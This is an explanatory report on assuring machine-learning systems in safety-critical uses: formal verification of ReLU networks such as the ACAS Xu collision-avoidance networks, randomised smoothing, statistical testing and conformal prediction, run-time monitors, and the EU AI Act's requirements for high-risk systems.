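Verification is difficult because the number of cases can grow exponentially. Halving the range of every input once produces 4 pieces for two inputs, but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Similarly, n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the whole difficulty to the activation functions, because without them a network is only linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle easily. A practical verifier has to avoid examining most of the cases.

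### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration of proving properties of neural networks. Until then, dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

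The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs altogether, and it computes a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice.

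With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The team's verifier, Reluplex, postpones choosing between these combinations. It builds on the simplex method, which solves linear problems by adjusting variables step by step until they meet every constraint. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables and lets them disagree temporarily. It then repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on the variables as it runs, and the team found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to fix the states of the rest.

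To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds. The team checked ten properties of the networks, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
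| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

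The counterexample exposed a real fault, an input on which the network contradicted the original table, and the team said that retraining would deal with it. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so in this case the proof tool confirmed what testing had found. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks the team tried, but the fault lay in the property itself. It stated that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice when the intruder is far away and slow, but the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the team learned that this was acceptable.

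The team also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points. At one of them, Reluplex found an input change within δ = 0.05 that altered the advice, and it proved that no such change exists within δ = 0.025. Proof time rose steeply with the radius. At another point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

These results support the case for proofs, with two qualifications. First, the properties concern the advice, and Katz and colleagues left for later work whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision. Second, the evidence was harder to recheck than it ideally would be. *DeepSafe* describes Reluplex as sound and complete, and Katz and colleagues prove this for the algorithm, but their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. They measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this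 did not guarantee soundness. They planned to provide certificates that an outsider could check, but had not yet done so.

Researchers have since built much stronger verifiers. Soltanalian (2026) notes in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that verification competitions show continuing progress and large differences in difficulty between problems.

### How hard verification is

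Katz and colleagues also proved that no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For each clause, they build a small piece of network that takes the three terms as q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 0 or 1, and computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

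This is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. Its output equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true, so proving that the output never gets that high is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. (An extra piece of network keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It would also quickly solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Finding a violation of a property is itself in NP, because anyone can check a proposed violation by running the network, so the problem is NP-complete. Whether every problem in NP can be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most experts expect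 the answer to be no.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It stated that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

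Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that these results have lost their support but could still be true. One of them concerns the verification of ReLU networks, which divide their inputs into regions and compute a linear function within each. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n nodes in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and a brute-force verifier examines them all. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that if the hypothesis held, brute force would be essentially the best possible method. That conclusion no longer has support, and a much better general method could exist.

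Other hardness results stand. The problems that Froese and colleagues study are still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after a little random noise is added to all the weights, which might remove the contrived patterns that make verification difficult. The proof assumes that some NP problems have no quick randomised solutions, but it does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The result concerns the worst starting networks, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

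The refutation changes nothing at present for the verifiers that engineers use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best practical solvers. He also explains that it doesn't speed up many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A verifier that translated its network into 3-SAT would probably get no speed-up for the same reason.

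Whole systems are even harder to verify. Seshia and colleagues expect that for many AI-based systems, such as a car whose software interacts with continuous motion, no algorithm can settle every verification question. They therefore recommend combining proofs at design time with monitoring and a verified backup during use.

### Guarantees from random samples

Randomised smoothing avoids the explosion of cases in exchange for a small, known chance of error. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so the number of ReLUs does not matter. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For a chest X-ray, a program makes many copies of the image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. It runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. This majority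 vote is a new, smoothed classifier.

Suppose the original classifier gives the leading label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every image closer to the original than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

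The guarantee works because noise blurs the difference between neighbouring images. If someone alters the image by a distance r, its noisy copies also shift by r, but many of them could still be noisy copies of the original. In the worst case, the leading label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, it is still at least 75% at a distance of 0.3, and it cannot fall to one half until the distance reaches 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

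Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The radius of 0.64 is therefore not comparable with the δ of local robustness defined above, which limits the change to each pixel separately. On a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 spread evenly alters each pixel by about 0.003, less than one step on a scale of 256 greys. A change of the same size to a single pixel could turn it from dark grey to near-white.

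Nobody knows p exactly, so the program uses the samples to estimate a cautious lower limit for it. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius rises to about 1.9.

The 99.9% describes the sampling procedure, meaning that for any given image, the random draws will lead the program to overstate p at most once in a thousand runs. If the lower limit on p is correct, no change within the radius can alter the label, so the 99.9% is not the share of small changes that are harmless. It is also not the probability that the label is medically right. Because it applies to one image at a time, up to ten of 10,000 certified images might be expected to carry a certificate based on an overstated p. An authority that accepted this evidence would have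 to decide how many such errors it could allow.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. A hospital that ran the original network on clean images would have no guarantee, so it has to run the network on many noisy copies of each X-ray and take the majority vote. The vote is based on a sample, which adds another small chance of error when the vote is close.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises smoothing beyond normally distributed noise in the inputs. It applies the method to the labels in the training data, to guarantee that a prediction would stay the same even if an attacker had changed some of them.

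## The case for relying on tests and run-time monitors

Some engineers and regulators would accept a learned system whose workings nobody can follow (a black box), as long as its maker measures how often it goes wrong and limits the damage when it does. The evidence would come from testing the system on a good sample of cases and from a second component that can step in when the first one fails, so the maker would not need a readable model or a proof about its weights.

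### Medicines that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium steadies mood. They use these drugs because patients who take them do better. London would hold learned systems to the same standard. The maker would show in realistic trials that the system does a specific task well, and doctors would use it only for that task. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for their lower accuracy.

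London also thinks that a good explanation can mislead. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

He reads the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues. He thinks the mistake was using the model to judge who needed intensive care, which its data could not show, and that the remedy is to validate the decision itself. A trial of the admission decisions probably would have exposed the fault, but only through what happened to asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent home, whereas the graph exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

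One such trial, MASAI in Sweden, randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read in the standard way by two radiologists or with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for the radiologists. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings, though chance could account for that difference. None of these results depends on knowing why the AI flagged a particular mammogram.

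### Where the comparison with drugs weakens

A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another, but a learned system may not. This is the most damaging reply to London. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, quotes a version of it. For example, a network that detects eye disease in diabetics outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many photographs taken in poor lighting at a Thai hospital.

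Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, trace part of this weakness to opacity. Suppose a model diagnoses COVID-19 from a patient's symptoms. As the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change, the model will become less accurate, but people can foresee this only if they know which symptoms it uses. Developers usually discover shortcuts, such as relying on the word "portable" on an X-ray, only after a model has begun to misclassify images.

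Blackman and Veerapen disagree, arguing that poor transfer comes from the training data and that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in those data without an explanation of any single output. They add that a wrong answer can still come with an explanation that looks rational. Comparing patients with the training data works well for age or ethnicity, which developers tend to record, but less well for the lighting in a clinic, which nobody may have thought to report. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore want makers to publish the conditions under which the results hold, including the intended users, the hardware, and the source and processing of the data, much as a drug label gives the dose and lists the patients who should not take it.

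Hatherley and colleagues also object that accurate outputs do not guarantee healthier patients. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, especially if they are experts or have seen it make a mistake. They may also follow it when they shouldn't. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, describe a study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which experienced doctors who were already confident did worse with AI support, because on the rare occasions when it changed their minds, they tended to switch to a wrong diagnosis. They also mention a system for childhood cataracts that looked better than doctors in an earlier study but was less accurate than senior consultants in a randomised trial. These findings count against approving a system on its accuracy alone, but not against London's standard, since it took studies of doctors and systems at work to produce them.

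### An audit built on statistics

Few products are tested in trials with tens of thousands of participants. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper procedure that the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz and has used in audits. Its central idea, "functional trustworthiness", requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements that reflect the risk, and a statistical test of those requirements on independently drawn samples.

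The domain definition describes how the inputs arise and the technical conditions for recording them, such as camera settings. It must also specify how to draw a sample, which an ordinary operational design domain often leaves out. Schweighofer and colleagues show why this matters with a system that checks painted metal parts for scratches, where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If auditors pick parts at random, a system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80%. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, the same system scores 50%, and any system must be right about at least 60% of the red parts to reach 80%. Equal numbers are not always better, because red parts may be too rare to deserve half the weight. With either method, readers need to know how the auditors chose the parts to interpret the score.

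The maker derives the minimum requirements from the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis, preferably before development starts. An auditor then tests whether the system meets them all, with a single limit on the chance of wrongly confirming any of them. Without such a limit, 20 independent tests at the 5% level could have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false confirmation.

The auditors' list of typical mistakes is probably the most useful part of the paper:

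- Makers trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they meant to sell it across Europe.
- Instead of photographing parts under certain operating conditions, they imitated the conditions with image filters, so neither training nor testing included the real ones.
- They put images from one video sequence into both the training data and the test data. This is a form of data leakage, in which the test partly measures what the model has memorised.
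- They ignored odd cases that pointed to a systematic fault because the overall score looked good enough.
- They used a test set too small to support any confident conclusion.

Under the scheme, developers should still use explanations to look for likely failures and leakage. Auditors met some makers who trusted a model too much because a heat map highlighted the middle of the object, and others who showed users explanations as a sign of reliability when they should have given an estimate of uncertainty.

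### How many tests are enough

How large a test set has to be is a matter of arithmetic. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that p is below one in a thousand, a tester needs enough tests that a system with p = 0.001 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

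The tester therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. For small p, a convenient shortcut is 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 200 (99.5% accuracy) | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of tests required from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than the required one in 1,000, has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure.

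Claims about subgroups need their own samples. To support a claim of 99.5% accuracy on red parts alone, the auditor needs 598 red parts, which would take a random draw of about 3,000 parts from production. All these figures hold only if the tests come from the conditions of use and the system stays the same. If the maker retrains the network, the auditor strictly has to start the count again.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of individual tests. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft to be rarer than once per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 342 years for a thousand.

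### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded from this kind of arithmetic, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), that no statistical method can establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also examined the obvious ways around the problem, including reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults during debugging. They found that these models still require excessive testing.

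Separate teams could also write several versions of the program and let the versions check one another. Suppose that each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, which about 300,000 hours of testing could show. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But someone has to justify the assumption of independence, and direct evidence about joint failures would take billions of hours of running the versions side by side, which is the testing the engineers wanted to avoid. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to let engineers assume it.

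Others share their caution but still think reliability can be quantified. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, holds that the reliability people can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case. Because they cannot do so in every case, he expects standards to omit quantification, and warns that makers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His point matters for learned systems. A few thousand well-chosen X-rays can support a claim of one error in a thousand, which is enough for a classifier that works alongside a radiologist. Testing alone can't support the much lower error rate required of a function whose failure would destroy an aircraft.

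### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a black-box model's answers will include the correct one by letting the model return several possible answers instead of one. The rate follows from a theorem, so this is a formal probabilistic guarantee, but the method uses only the model's outputs.

Suppose a classifier gives each chest X-ray three scores that add up to 1, for "collapsed lung", "pneumonia" and "normal". To be right 95% of the time, the maker takes 999 labelled X-rays that played no part in training and proceeds as follows:

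1. For each X-ray, calculate 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct label. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest, q. Say that it is 0.85.
3. For a new X-ray, report every label for which 1 minus the score is at most q. Here that means every label with a score of at least 0.15.

If a new X-ray scores 0.60 for collapsed lung, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.10 for normal, the doctor receives the first two labels and knows that the image is ambiguous. In general, with n labelled cases and an accepted error rate α, q is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

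P(the reported set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new case's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th, and 950 of those ranks place it at or below q. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor classifier, though the lists of labels it returns will be long.

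The promised error rate is an average over all cases. In the metal-parts factory, a method that is always right about blue parts and right about red ones 75% of the time is right 95% of the time overall (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75). The maker can fix this by calibrating each colour separately, if there are enough labelled parts of each. Like testing, the method also needs many labelled cases to support a low error rate. A rate of one in a thousand takes at least 999, and one in a billion takes nearly a billion, because with fewer the procedure has to report every label every time.

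Exchangeability is also easy to lose. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks it, and several images of one patient in the calibration data can too. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because a program draws the random noise from a known distribution. Conformal prediction requires the hospital's future patients to resemble its past ones, which no theorem can guarantee.

### Fencing in an unverified model

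When testing cannot show that a model is safe enough, engineers can try to make its errors harmless. This is called run-time assurance, and its standard form is the Simplex design, which control engineers devised in the 1990s. An unverified model proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether a simpler, conventionally verified fallback could still keep the system safe after that action. If so, a switch lets the action through. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback.

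Run-time monitoring is attractive for certification because only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the strictest evidence. All three can be conventional software with requirements and traceable code. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, follows this principle.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration of collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each produce a plan for avoiding an intruding aircraft. The monitor predicts the path each plan would produce, compares it with the intruder's predicted path, and selects a plan. The team tested the system with encounters from different directions, a moving storm, and a network deliberately made defective. Cofer also gives a good reason for using such a monitor. When his colleagues ran a formal verifier on a Boeing collision-avoidance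 network, they found that it always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but could fail to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

The monitor has to act while the fallback still has time to work. If two aircraft approach each other at 200 metres per second and the fallback needs 15 seconds to turn away, the monitor must raise the alarm at least 3 kilometres before they reach the minimum distance. The fallback must also be able to bring the aircraft to a safe state. In an earlier demonstration, Cofer and colleagues applied run-time assurance to a taxiing aircraft that relied on a neural network to judge its position from camera images. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop when the monitor raises an alarm, which is impossible in flight.

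Simplex works best where checking an action is much easier than choosing it. A collision monitor needs only positions, speeds and some geometry. The radiologist is an excellent fallback for the chest X-ray classifier, but no simple program can tell when the classifier has missed a collapsed lung. If engineers had such a program, they would use it in place of the classifier. AVSI's open questions include whether Simplex monitors can serve every machine learning application, even very complex ones, and under what conditions they cannot work.

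### The errors that get through

The risk that remains is easy to write down:

rate of uncaught errors = rate of dangerous errors × share of them that the monitor misses

Suppose a model makes one dangerous error per thousand hours. If a monitor misses 1% of these errors, one gets through every 100,000 hours. But if the model and the monitor use the same camera, fog may make both fail. If the monitor misses half of the model's errors for this reason, one gets through every 2,000 hours. The calculation must therefore use the share of the model's actual errors that the monitor misses. An authority can learn very little from the monitor's average record on other faults, which can be far better. Butler and Finelli found the same lack of independence in separately written programs. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the monitor a different sensor and a different method.

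To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors, engineers would need to see it catch 299 of them without a miss. A model that makes one such error per thousand hours would take about 34 years of continuous operation to produce that many. For the same model to average one uncaught error per billion hours, the monitor could miss no more than one dangerous error in a million. Engineers therefore create errors on purpose, as Collins did with its defective network, but a planted fault may be easier to catch than one that arises in training.

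This may be why the FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) does not treat monitors as a solution. The project ran from 2021 to 2024 and assessed run-time assurance and contingency management, which means planning what to do when something fails. The report recommends standards and certification processes written for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and how people work with such systems.

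### False alarms

A stricter monitor misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the model once a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. It would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the model makes one dangerous error per thousand hours, there would be 3,600 false alarms for every real one, and a pilot would soon learn to ignore the monitor.

An automatic switch does not lose concentration as a human monitor can, but each takeover has its own risk. If false alarms trigger the fallback once every 100 hours, and the fallback leads to an accident once in 10,000 takeovers, the monitor adds one accident per million hours. A certification authority should include these accidents when it assesses the system's risk.

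False alarms also deny people the service they came for. Genin and Grote give the example of Google Health's system for diabetic eye disease, installed in 11 Thai clinics. The system accepted only high-quality photographs to protect its accuracy. It rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' photographs, many because of poor lighting, and the clinics asked those patients to return another day. The check may have prevented wrong diagnoses, but some patients probably never came back.

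### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When no one can check an output directly, a monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data. It might measure how far an image is from the training images, or run several networks and check whether their outputs differ. Cofer's list of tools includes a method that does part of this calculation in advance and the rest during use. If an X-ray differs too much from the training data, the system passes it to a radiologist.

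Developers cannot test such a detector on every kind of unfamiliar input. They can try photographs of cats, X-rays of knees and images from another make of scanner, but the results will show only how the detector handles those kinds of input. Also, some inputs that look strange are harmless. For language models, it is hard even to define an unfamiliar input, since almost any text may be a legitimate request.

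Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. Schweighofer and colleagues warn of systems that fail to detect concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. After a virus mutates, the right diagnosis for a patient with a cough and a fever may change, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs won't register any difference because the symptoms are the same. Someone has to keep comparing the system's answers with later, reliable diagnoses to notice the change. Such a detector would not have helped with the pneumonia model either, because the training data already contained plenty of patients with asthma.

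## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act relies mainly on tests, documentation and human supervision. It requires explanations in a few places, usually conditionally, and never requires a formal proof.

The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first is stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recognising faces, marking exams, choosing job applicants and scoring borrowers. The second is systems embedded in products that EU product law already covers. Medical devices such as the chest X-ray classifier usually belong here, while aviation regulators only have to take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that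 uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank, is the deployer.

### The duties and the evidence for them

| Article | Duty | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Risk analysis and tests |
| 10 | Use suitable training and test data | Records of the data |
| 11 and Annex IV | Keep a technical file | Documents |
| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | Logs from use |
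| 13 | Enable deployers to interpret the output | Instructions, sometimes explanations |
| 14 | Enable people to supervise and stop the system | Controls and information for the overseer |
| 15 | Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Tests |
| 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected (the deployer's duty) | Explanation of one case |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation before a system goes on sale. The European Commission's consolidated text says a system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This does not require an account of how the system produced the output. A radiologist can interpret a score of 0.8 for a collapsed lung if the instructions state what proportion of patients with that score have one, even if nobody knows which pixels the network used.

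The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose network offers no explanations could argue that this requirement does not apply. A stricter reader could answer that some outputs, such as a low credit score, cannot be used appropriately without an explanation.

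Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. In effect, it makes a person the run-time monitor. The oversight must be effective, but the article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. Its most concrete rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

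Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without giving a number. Providers must declare the accuracy they measured and the metrics they used. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which may involve backups. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A proof of local robustness would be good evidence of this protection, but a provider can report the results of simulated attacks instead. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls for documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions.

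*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty in the wording is that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" may set different standards, because a model can be robust enough for its purpose and still be less robust than a more expensive training method could have made it.

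Article 9 comes closest to setting a measurable standard. Providers must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, much as the TÜV AUSTRIA auditors recommend, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain. Much of the list concerns testing, including signed and dated test reports and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The file must also describe the system's general logic, what the designers made it optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. For an additive model like the one for pneumonia, the provider could give this description in full, because the model's curves show how it computes each prediction. For a large neural network, the provider would probably describe the layout and the training objective, which reveal little about what the network learned.

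### Who may look inside the model

No one outside the company routinely examines the inside of a model. Under Annex VII, an outside body assessing a system reads the technical file and may have full access to the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run its own. It can see the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, and only after "all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and proved insufficient.

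Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, face similar limits. Article 74(13) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives them access to the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if testing and documents have proved insufficient. They could learn little about a neural network from its source code without the learned weights.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has had a broader power to order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. This power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

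Annex VII has examiners start with tests and ask for the model last. That order suits someone who shares London's view of medicine, but it does little to catch faults like the asthma pattern, because an examiner who sees good test scores has no reason to ask for the model.

### Who does the checking

Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the requirements. The outside bodies that take part, called notified bodies, are usually private companies that a member state has designated.

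| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including education, hiring, credit and policing | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Systems in products under EU product law | Whoever assesses the product under that law |

A provider that assesses itself checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares the technical file with the requirements, and confirms that the development process matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions for this assessment, such as whether the provider has a risk management system and high-quality datasets.

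Most stand-alone high-risk systems will never be certified in the strict sense, because their own providers assess them. The Act still sets the same requirements for them as for a face-recognition system that a notified body has examined.

For products, the AI requirements become part of the existing assessment. A manufacturer that may assess its own product because it follows harmonised standards can still do so only if it also follows harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies for products may assess AI systems for now if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for a separate designation by 28 January 2028.

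### Standards that are not ready

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but must then justify their own solution in the technical file. The Act doesn't define words like "appropriate", so the committees that write the standards will largely decide what those words mean in practice.

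The work belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, and it is late. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the position in July 2026:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published as EN 18286 |
| Risk management | Draft |
| Logging | Draft |
| Transparency | Draft |
| Human oversight | Draft |
| Accuracy | Draft for computer vision |
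| Robustness | No major draft with this title |

The last row is surprising because the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects the Commission asked the two bodies to cover. The data sheet names only 17 of the 35 texts in preparation, so one of the others may cover robustness.

EN 18286 is the first standard made for the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it enters into force on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a company manages its work, and a company can meet it and still build an inaccurate model.

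CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up work on the AI standards. Normally a draft goes to national members for comment, in the enquiry stage, and then to a formal vote. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced that AI drafts could skip the vote after a positive enquiry. The committee will deal with any comments in the next version, so a known flaw could remain in the first version providers rely on. The drafts on risk management and logging reached the enquiry in May 2026.

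Engineers who want to prove robustness already have an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 of 2023. It gives a method for selecting and applying formal methods to neural networks, and covers several kinds of property:

- stability, whether the output stays the same across a set of inputs
- sensitivity, how far the output can move when the inputs change
- relevance, how much each input contributes to the output
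- reachability, whether the network can lead to a given state

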